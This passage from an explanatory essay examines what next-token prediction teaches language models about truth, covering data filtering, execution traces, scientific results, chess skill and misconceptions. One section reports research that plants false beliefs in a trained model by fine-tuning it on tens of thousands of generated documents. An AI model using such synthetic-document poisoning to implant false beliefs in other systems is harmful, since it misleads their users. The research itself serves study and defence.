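| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Structured data | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
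| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

FineWeb-Edu raises the share of encyclopedia-style articles 4.2-fold and that of academic writing 3.6-fold. DCLM also raises both, but it raises the share of blogs and comments too, and nearly triples that of fiction. In the grouping above, text that tries to sell or persuade falls from 18.8% to 8.6% with FineWeb-Edu and 5.1% with DCLM, while text that reports what authors believe rises to 80% and 84%, respectively. Structured data and documentation together stay below 5% with both filters, so filtering mostly replaces advertising with sincere writing and adds little recorded data.

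Neither filter checks whether a page is true. A well-organized explanation of why bats are blind, which they are not, might pass both. Wettig and colleagues tested how much of the filters' benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats they select. They kept each filter's mix but picked the pages within each topic and format at random. This preserved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on nine benchmarks, but only 35% of DCLM's. So FineWeb-Edu helps mainly because it favors certain topics and formats, while DCLM's gain depends more on which pages it picks within them. Some of DCLM's gain could come from picking more accurate pages, but the experiment did not measure accuracy.

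The researchers also trained 512 small models on different mixes of formats to predict which mix best prepares a model for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. The predicted mix is 16.8% academic writing, six times the normal share, and contains almost no spam or user reviews. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, the predicted mix has less academic writing than usual and is one-fifth tutorials. Text that teaches exam facts well is therefore quite different from typical web text.

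In models with about 1.4 billion parameters, training on such text raised exam scores but made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, where blogs and product pages outnumber encyclopedia articles by almost ten to one. Wettig and colleagues trained each model on the same amount of either filtered or unfiltered text, then measured how well it predicted unfiltered web pages it had not seen. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 34.3% on MMLU, compared with 30.3% for the model trained on unfiltered text and 25% for guessing, but its loss on the web pages was 0.28 bits per token higher. The DCLM model scored 33.4%, and its loss was 0.21 bits per token higher than that of the model trained on unfiltered text.

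## Tables, logs, measurements and program output

Structured data make up only 2.1% of web tokens, but recorded data reward knowledge of the world more directly than other text does. When an instrument or a program produces the text, the chain from world to belief to text (W → B → T) shortens to W → T. A model predicting a weather station's log benefits from knowledge of the local weather but not from working out what the station's owner believes.

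People still decide what to measure, how to round it and what to publish, so predicting recorded data also takes some knowledge of people. How much of this knowledge is needed depends on the type of record.

### Program output

The code on a page often determines a program's output completely. For example, a function might start from a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and count the steps until it reaches 1. From 6 it goes to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the output is 8. Suppose a page shows this code and its output for a starting number from 1 to 20, each equally likely. A predictor that uses only how often each output occurs has an average loss of 3.92 bits on the output, while one that works through the steps has no loss.

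Some outputs also depend on things the page doesn't show, such as the time of day or a random number. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which describes a method for producing synthetic code to train on, ran each program three times and dropped about 75% of them because their logs were empty or inconsistent. Output written in a code comment can also reflect a programmer's belief, which may be wrong, if the programmer typed the expected result without running the code.

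Ordinary source code seldom shows the values its variables take. A model can learn from a line such as `x = foo(y)` what such lines look like, but not what x will be. Since 2025, several groups have therefore trained models on execution traces, which log a program's variables after each step. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) gives an example in which a program calls a function with 3, the function adds 1, and the trace records x as 3 and then y as 4.

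In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues trained Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model on execution traces of about 300,000 Python functions. They tested it on CruxEval, a set of 800 short functions whose output a model has to predict. The original model got 37.8% right. Training on final outputs alone raised this to 49.3%, and training on traces raised it to 79.7% when the model wrote out the changed variables at each step. In one run simulating a binary counter, a version that kept only the program's current state made 14,055 correct predictions in a row.

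Meta's own follow-up, *CWM* (FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), was much larger, with more than 120 million traced functions. It included a controlled comparison of two 8-billion-parameter models, only one of which had traces in its training text. The traces raised accuracy on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model with traces scored 18.4% and the one without scored 18.6%. Traces record what programs do, and the model learned this from them, but the knowledge didn't help it fix bugs.

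Even within program execution, learning was uneven. Rahmani tested the team's final model on programs that applied five functions in a row. It was right every time on numbers, lists and other types besides text strings, though each of these types had only ten programs. On strings, it was right 25% of the time. Rahmani attributes the errors on strings mainly to how text is split into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token on their own but can split differently inside a longer string, so the model may fail to find them there.

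An execution trace can be written as prose that reads like a tutorial. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes using a language model to rewrite traces as plain-language explanations, then discarding any explanation whose final output didn't match the program's actual output.

In ordinary pretraining, the output often follows the code directly, with no intermediate steps on the page. The model has to produce its prediction at once, so the training rewards only as much computation as the network can do before the next token. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) gives a sense of what this costs. It tested models on 400 cases from contest programs, textbook algorithms and a software library, without letting them run any code. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

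| What the model had to predict | With extended reasoning | With minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is an assistant, not a base model, so the right-hand column is only a rough guide to prediction during pretraining. The context fully determines the answers in these tasks, but a model can still have a high loss on such text because working out the answer takes too many steps.

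### Weather tables and sports scores

In a weather table, chance matters much more. Suppose that the daily highs in a large collection of tables have a standard deviation of 10 °C, while those for one city in July have a standard deviation of 3 °C. Suppose also that knowing the previous day's high reduces this to 2.1 °C. If the temperatures roughly follow a bell curve and the tables give whole degrees, the lowest possible losses are:

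| What the predictor knows | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| The overall spread of temperatures | 5.4 |
| The city and the month | 3.6 |
| The city, the month and the previous day's high | 3.1 |

Knowing the climate and how weather persists reduces the loss by 2.3 bits per reading. Measurements from nearby stations would reduce it further, but if they aren't in the text and the model hasn't memorized them, it can't predict the remaining variation. If the next column converts the rounded high to Fahrenheit, a model that knows the formula has no loss there.

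Rounding is a human choice, and it affects the loss. Reporting tenths of a degree instead of whole degrees adds about 3.3 bits per reading, nearly all of them unpredictable. An observer who reads a thermometer by eye might write down only even numbers. Learning that habit, which is a fact about the observer rather than the weather, would reduce a predictor's loss by about one bit per reading.

Predicting a sports score also involves both knowledge and chance. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, give the example of a table tennis fan who guesses who will win the next set. The fan can use what they know about the players but can't foresee the breeze that will deflect the ball. If the stronger player wins 70% of sets, a predictor with only this information has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the winner's name.

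The score is partly predictable from the rules. The first player with at least 11 points and a lead of at least two wins the set. If the loser scored 9, the winner must have scored 11, and if the loser scored 12, the winner must have scored 14. A predictor that has learned these rules has no loss on the winner's score if the loser's score appears earlier in the text.

After the match, many pages may repeat the result. A model that has memorized it can predict the score in a new report with no loss, however unlikely the result was beforehand. So a chance event doesn't always make the text about it unpredictable, though it does for a local match that only one page mentions.

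### Results sections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, cites the results sections of scientific papers as an example of text that is harder to predict than to write. The researchers ran the experiment and reported what happened, but a predictor has to predict the results from the methods.

Luo and colleagues tested language models on their benchmark, BrainBench, which has 200 test cases based on abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each case pairs a real abstract with a version in which neuroscientists changed the result but kept the text coherent. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the two versions and counted the better-predicted one as its choice, so BrainBench tests prediction loss directly.

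The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about the topic of a test case reached 66.2%. The base models did better than versions trained for conversation. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers showed the models only the sentences with the results, so the models must also have used the background and methods. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none.

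The models scored higher than the neuroscientists, and the difficulty of abstracts for models and for experts correlated at only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. If the models had learned only what neuroscientists expect, they should have scored about as well as the experts and done worst on the same abstracts. The results are evidence that predicting papers can teach a model regularities that individual experts don't know.

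According to *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text with its order reversed also did very well on BrainBench. This weakens the case that high BrainBench scores show an understanding of brains, because these models can't have reasoned from methods to results in the order a scientist would. Statistical links between methods and findings may be enough to score well, as long as they hold in both directions.

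BrainBench also tests whether a model can predict published results, which may differ from what experiments find. Suppose that 30% of the experiments in a field find an effect, and that researchers publish 90% of those but only 30% of the others. Then 56% of the published experiments report an effect. When predicting whether a published paper reports an effect, a model that uses the true rate of 30% has an average loss of 1.20 bits, while one that uses 56% has a loss of 0.99 bits. To predict papers well, a model has to learn the 56% rate. To recover the true rate from it, the model would also need information about how researchers choose what to publish.

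Fabricated figures come from a person's mind rather than from a measurement, so modeling that person helps predict them. Suppose someone invents a hundred digits that should look random and avoids writing the same digit twice in a row. A predictor that recognizes this has nine candidates for each new digit instead of ten, which saves 0.15 bits per digit, or about 15 bits in total. The lack of repeats is also evidence of fabrication, since a truly random sequence of this length would avoid them only about once in 34,000 tries. The loss rewards a model for detecting the fabrication, but the model learns nothing from these digits about what an honest measurement would have shown.

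### Facts that no single record states

Many records together can reveal a fact that none of them contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could find such a fact. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337", then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements for each city. Each statement gave only the distance or direction between the renamed city and a known one at least 2,000 km away. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

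When the researchers then asked which city "City 50337" was, the model named it correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also often identify the country and a typical local food in multiple-choice questions. None of the training examples contained these questions, and the model could not reason before answering.

Prediction loss rewards this inference for the same reason it rewards storing a latitude for each city instead of a belief about each pair of cities. A position takes only two numbers and, combined with a map of the known cities, predicts thousands of distances. The team also ran an experiment with coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could identify which coin a GPT-3.5 model had trained on from the probabilities it gave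 when asked about the coin's bias.

A base model could in principle combine flight distances and sunset times in this way, and learn that Rome is farther north than New York even if most authors who compare the two get it wrong. But the experiment made the inference easier than it would be on the web. GPT-3.5 had already learned where the other cities were, every statement used the same label for the hidden city, and the training data contained little besides these statements. In a test without labels, where the model had to identify the two functions that produced a set of numbers, it did better than chance but poorly. Even in the city experiment, the model's distance estimates were much worse for places less than 2,000 km away, although someone who knows that the city is Paris can estimate those distances too.

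### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Training on recorded data can reward accurate prediction without rewarding the explanation a scientist would want. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens recording planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

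The researchers then trained the model further to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A computer search for the formula that best fit the model's answers gave a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

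One explanation is that the model didn't need to calculate forces. The researchers had left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed an ellipse. A predictor can infer the ellipse from earlier positions, as Johannes Kepler did, and use it to predict later ones.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence that transformers do this. They attributed part of the earlier failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for nearby positions. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers directly on numerical coordinates. When a network was given 100 earlier positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read from its activations more accurately (R² about 0.998) than the forces (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two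 positions, the forces could be read more accurately (about 0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse (about 0.9).

The networks that saw more positions also predicted the orbits more accurately, so in this setting lower prediction error was associated with Kepler's description rather than Newton's. Kepler's description was correct for these orbits, which were ellipses, but it doesn't apply to a rocket that fires its engine. The training data contained no such cases, so the loss could not favor Newton's more general theory. If the simulated planets had pulled on each other strongly enough to distort their orbits, calculating forces would have improved the predictions.

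A model that has read Newton's law in a textbook won't necessarily apply it to a table of numbers. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without mentioning that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor.

The researchers found a similar gap with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal at least 99% of the time. They then trained a network further to reconstruct the board. It often misplaced some pieces, but the board it produced still allowed the correct legal moves. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so an ideal predictor would distinguish them. The transformers trained on hidden Markov models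 did this with states that implied the same next symbol.

These results are compatible because the hidden Markov experiments tested what a linear readout could recover from a network's activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relied on when it learned a new task from a few examples. With more examples, the Othello networks benefited from their earlier training. A transformer that had learned to predict moves before it was trained to judge which player had more pieces on the board was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not learned to predict moves first.

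## Shared misconceptions and scattered errors

When people write from memory or work something out for themselves, the most common answer can be right even if most of them are wrong, as long as their wrong answers are spread across many different ones.

Suppose a hundred authors work out 17 × 24, another hundred name the capital of Australia, and only 40 in each group are right. The other 60 in the first group make scattered errors, slipping at different points and arriving at twelve different numbers, five authors to each number. The other 60 in the second group share a misconception, and all write "Sydney".

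| | 17 × 24 | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40% | 40% |
| Most common wrong answer | 5% | 60% |
| All wrong answers together | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of the right answer at temperature 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| Chance of the right answer at temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |

Temperature is a setting for generating text from a model. At a temperature of 1, answers come up as often as the model's probabilities imply. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which favors the likelier answers. At 0, it always picks the likeliest answer.

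An ideal predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 in both cases. For the multiplication, 408 is eight times as likely as any other number, so picking the most likely answer gives the right result. This doesn't mean that the predictor gives answers extra probability for being right, since it puts 60% of its probability on wrong answers, just as it does for Australia.

### Outvoting scattered errors

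A model can outperform everyone whose work it learned from if their errors are scattered enough. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on online chess games, limiting each model to games by players up to a set skill rating. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500.

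The low temperature was essential. The researchers prove that a model that samples from the average of its experts' choices can't do better on average than the best expert, as long as each expert is equally likely to have produced any given example. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Weak players may play sensibly until one serious blunder, but they blunder in different positions, so the most common move is usually reasonable.

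The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were too uniform, and they found that moves in common positions did vary less in that data. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. If players rated 1500 mostly overlook the same things, a vote among them can't correct those oversights.

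Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, produced the same effect with written facts. They invented a hundred experts, each of whom knew only 20% of a set of fictional facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. The researchers note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't always work. Even then, a model can do well if people write mostly about what they know.

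### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

A majority vote gives the right answer only if that answer is more common than any one wrong answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training gives the truth any advantage beyond its frequency. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, such as equations to solve and expressions to factor. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

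In one version of the text, the errors were random. For example, a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the wrong solutions always followed the same false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Krestnikov measured how much of the probability the correct solution received, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for the same problem:

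share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, the measure's null value, however many forms the error can take. The more common measure, pair accuracy, is the percentage of problems for which a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution. When errors are random, a model that matches frequencies can score near 100% on pair accuracy without favoring the truth, because it gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among many wrong ones.

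| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, only the largest of these models gave the correct solutions more than half of the probability. With a second set of texts, in which each solution appeared separately, the result at that size was nearly the same, 59.4%, and the advantage for correct solutions began at 12 million parameters.

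Small models give some probability to wrong solutions even when their training data contains none, because they are bad at mathematics. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the largest put 99.7% of the probability on correct solutions, but the smallest put only 64.1%. The smaller models' low shares therefore don't show a preference for errors.

An ideal predictor would also score 50%, since right and wrong solutions were equally common. The extra nine points are therefore a slight prediction error, which adds about 0.02 bits per problem to the model's loss. A natural explanation is that a network can work out correct solutions but has to memorize random errors, and it does not memorize all of them. Krestnikov started from a related idea, that training favors whatever compresses best, but now treats it as an interpretation that the experiments did not confirm.

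When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. They favored the correct solution slightly less than 50% of the time because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to receive more probability. When both solutions had the same length, the models favored the correct one between 46.7% and 49.3% of the time.

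When the errors were consistent, the models ranked the more common answer higher. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions were false. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for each correct solution, the model with 86 million parameters still assigned 36.1% of the probability to the correct solution, although only 20% of the solutions were correct.

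The models' answers illustrate how the most likely answer differs from a preference. Krestnikov had models with 12 million parameters solve new problems by always picking the most likely next character. Those trained with random errors got 46.7% right, and those trained with a consistent false rule got 31.7%. Yet by the share measure, models of this size had no preference for the truth in either case.

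### What Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's first version claimed that the more complicated a false system was, the more strongly models preferred the truth. The current version withdraws that claim because the two experiments designed to show it actually measured how thinly the models spread probability over wrong answers.

In the first of these experiments, the wrong solutions followed a mix of false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the second, a single false rule used a table of between 1 and 64 numbers. As the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with only the wrong answer in the training text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with all the answers the table could produce. The models had not learned the larger tables, so they divided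 their probability among many possible wrong answers, and comparing the correct answer with just one of them made the truth look favored.

Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that the preference for truth appears at every model size and that consistent errors push the truth below chance. The below-chance result was an effect of solution length.

A new experiment by Krestnikov suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. Each wrong solution added one of ten fixed amounts to a product, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which amount, so a model could learn which error to expect. Krestnikov trained larger models for this test and scored them on new problems against one fixed set of possible errors. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% when the errors were random, about 5 points above the null, and 43.4% when they were learnable,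 about 7 points below it. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. The difference between random and learnable errors persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

These models still gave the correct solution more probability than the error that the text would have used, with 65.1% of the probability assigned to the two. Roughly a third of the total probability went to errors that the text would not have used for that problem, so the correct solution's low share of the total may partly reflect greater uncertainty in the models' arithmetic.

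At least one consistent falsehood did worse than the truth. The smallest table in the withdrawn experiment has only one number, so it amounts to a simple, consistent rule that makes the first multiplication in a solution wrong and leaves the later steps correct. The truth's share against this rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

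### Swapping names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov repeated the comparison with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia, mixing original and altered paragraphs in equal numbers. In the consistent version, every name had a fixed replacement, so France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. Models of all four sizes ranked the true version of a new paragraph higher in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so again they did not favor the true version.

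When Krestnikov replaced each name with a random one of the same type, the models ranked the true version higher in about 70% of pairs. This figure isn't evidence that the models preferred the truth, and Krestnikov draws no conclusion from it. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, so there were vastly more false versions than true ones, and a model that merely matched frequencies would have ranked the true version higher in nearly every pair. The share measure didn't show a preference either, because even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements, and a model trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the true name only 5.6% of the probability.

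The models trained on the consistent swap had read nothing else, and nothing in that text contradicted the swap, since a country was always called Japan and always had Tokyo as its capital. Most misconceptions on the web do conflict with other text. The belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, conflicts with every page that mentions the parliament in Canberra. One of Krestnikov's experiments gives a hint of what such conflicts might do. In the smallest models, adding steps that checked the results of a false rule in another area of mathematics raised pair accuracy from 47.2% to 70.9%. But Krestnikov measured this only with pair accuracy, which can rise without any change in preference.

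### False facts planted in a trained model

A model already trained on much of the web provides a more realistic test. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in the assistant model Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they used a language model to write about 40,000 varied documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

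The false facts ranged from plausible recent events to violations of basic science. One was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. After training, the model used the higher temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven and took it into account when estimating bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. It mostly kept to the planted facts even when the researchers told it that its recent training had contained something false, or had another model argue against those facts. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

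Slocum and colleagues also tested the planted facts with truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. For most of the facts, the probes labeled the planted claim true and the original fact false.

The method was less successful for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law in physics problems. But the model could identify the mistake when asked to find it in a passage that stated the false law. The probability that the model assigned to a false claim before training was a fairly good predictor of how well planting the claim would work (r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests).

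In a stricter test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained probes specifically to separate them. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes detected. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have responded to that difference.

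The model usually came to believe a planted fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, though the least plausible facts needed more. Paraphrases of a single description taught it to repeat a claim, but varied documents were much better at teaching it to apply the claim elsewhere. Popular misconceptions have this varied support on the web, where people repeat them in recipes, jokes and school essays. However, the planted documents probably had more influence than the same number of pages scattered through the web would have, because they came after the rest of the model's training and almost all agreed with each other.

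Even a belief that passes tests like these may not affect everything it should. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that planted documents worked well for creating new associations in a model but had unpredictable effects when they had to override old ones, even though the model appeared to believe the documents.

### Popular misconceptions and model size

TruthfulQA provided the first well-known evidence that better prediction could make models repeat more misconceptions. Lin and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

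Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck. They counted any answer that avoided a false claim as truthful, even an uninformative one like the smallest model's. This helped the small models, but it doesn't fully explain why larger models scored lower, since larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between given answers.

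Part of the effect could have come from how the researchers chose the questions, more than half of which they selected because the largest GPT-3 often got them wrong. But the GPT-Neo/J models, which weren't used to select questions, showed the same trend. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. So the larger models had learned more, including the popular misconceptions.

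Later results are more mixed. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared TruthfulQA scores for 63 base models from 16 families. In the families trained on ordinary web text, scores fell with size among small models and rose with size among larger ones. Amin puts the turning point at 0.12 billion parameters for OPT and 7 billion for Falcon. For Pythia it is 3.5 billion, but the margin of error extends to 13.4 billion, beyond the largest Pythia model, so that family alone is weak evidence that scores recover. Scores did not decline at any size in Phi and Qwen3, two families trained on more carefully selected data.

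The OLMo base models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters both scored 31.1%, although the larger one did 13.9 points better on a test of common sense. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports that accuracy rises with size within each family it covers, but scores can still be low. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 22.4% on TruthfulQA, below the roughly 26% expected from guessing, so it chose the popular wrong answers more often than random guessing would have.

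The decline that Lin and colleagues found therefore does not hold in general. A larger model better predicts the text that would follow a question, and whether that text contains the misconception depends on who seems to be writing. Some of the later improvement may also come from newer models having trained on the questions and their correct answers, which have been online since 2021.

### What a model represents when it predicts a mistake

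Chess is a good setting for testing whether a model that predicts people's mistakes also represents the right answers, because a chess program can determine the best move in a position with far more certainty than researchers can settle most questions about the world.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of 16 million games, which listed only the moves. A linear classifier could read the contents of 99.6% of the squares from the model's activations, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. A second classifier could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The model had learned to track both the board and the players' skill in order to predict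 the next move.

Karvonen then changed the skill estimate by adding or subtracting the difference between the model's average activations in games by strong and weak players. In ordinary games against a weak version of the chess program Stockfish, subtracting the difference reduced the model's win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%, though more than 98% of its moves were still legal. When games began with 20 random moves, the unmodified model won only 16.7%, and adding the difference raised this to 43.2%. The random moves may have made the players look weak, leading the model to predict weak play even though it was capable of better.

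In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts human chess moves and receives the player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a blunder for low-rated players and the best move for high-rated ones. They trained classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the model's activations. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. Maia-2 still represented threats when it predicted that a weak player would overlook them.

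The researchers also retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into moves, to choose the best move at every rating. For ratings below 1200, this raised the proportion of best moves on new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the activations already contained nearly everything needed to find the better move.

Predicting individual blunders remains difficult. *Otter* (2026) describes another model of human chess and reports that the model systematically underpredicts blunders and favors sensible moves. It calls this a limitation of all earlier models of this kind. Even an ideal predictor would show some of this. If a third of players blunder in a position but choose ten different bad moves, a sensible move can still be the most likely one, just as 408 was the most likely answer to the multiplication.

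Maia-2 would need to represent threats even if weak players never noticed them, because it also has to predict strong players, who respond to them. If a model were trained only on the games of people who all overlook the same threat, representing that threat would improve its predictions less. It would still help the model predict the opponent's reply, unless the opponent overlooked the threat too.

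## Inferring how reliable an author is

Estimating the players' skill helps a model predict chess moves, and estimating an author's reliability similarly helps it predict factual text. If the first few claims on a page are true, the later ones are more likely to be true, because authors who know their subject tend to get most things right. A model can therefore check each claim against what it has learned and use the result to predict the next one. This works whether an unreliable author is misinformed or lying.

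Suppose that half of all authors get 95% of two-answer questions right and the other half get 55% right. A predictor with access to the correct answers should assign a 75% probability to an unknown author's first claim being right. If it is right, the probability for the second claim rises to 80%, and after five right claims in a row, the probability for the sixth is 93%. If the first claim is wrong, the probability for the second falls to 59%.

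Suppose also that nothing else in the text hints at the answers. The average losses are then:

| What the predictor knows | Average loss per claim in bits |
|---|---|
| Neither the facts nor the type of author | 1.00 |
| The type of author only | 1.00 |
| The facts only | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.64 |

Knowing that an author is careful doesn't help a predictor that can't tell which answer a careful author would give. But knowing the facts saves a predictor 0.36 bits per claim if it also knows the type of author, compared with 0.19 bits if it doesn't. Estimating reliability therefore nearly doubles the reward for knowing the facts, which fits Burns and colleagues' suggestion that truth is a useful feature for predicting text.

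### A hidden true-or-false variable

The underlying assumption is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. To study how this pattern affects a network, they built a very simple data set that follows it.

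Each example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, which stand for a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute. Each example also has a hidden variable T. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, T is 0 and both attributes are random picks from a list of A possibilities.

Consider a predictor that has memorized all the correct attributes and now has to predict y′. If it knows T, its loss is zero when T is 1 and log₂ A when T is 0, for an average of (1 − ρ) log₂ A. If it ignores T, it gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest evenly over the others. For a long list of attributes, its average loss is then

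−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂((1 − ρ)/A) = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ A,

where H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). Knowing T therefore saves H(ρ) bits. This is a full bit if half the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are. The predictor can work out T from the first pair, because "France Rome" occurs only when T is 0, and "France Paris" almost only when T is 1.

Real authors are less consistent than this, so estimating their reliability helps less in predicting ordinary text. In the earlier example, 75% of claims are right, so the uncertainty about whether a given claim is right is H(0.75), or 0.81 bits. Knowing the type of author reduces this uncertainty by only 0.17 bits, because careless authors are often right and careful ones are sometimes wrong.

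### How a one-layer network checks a claim

Ravfogel and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer on these examples. In the simplest version, the network passes each token through a learned matrix and averages the results. For a subject such as France, the matrix adds the stored attribute, Paris, and subtracts France. For an attribute such as Rome, it adds the matching subject, Italy, and subtracts Rome. After "France Paris", the two tokens' contributions largely cancel. After "France Rome", they leave Paris minus Rome and Italy minus France, which makes the vector of activations longer.

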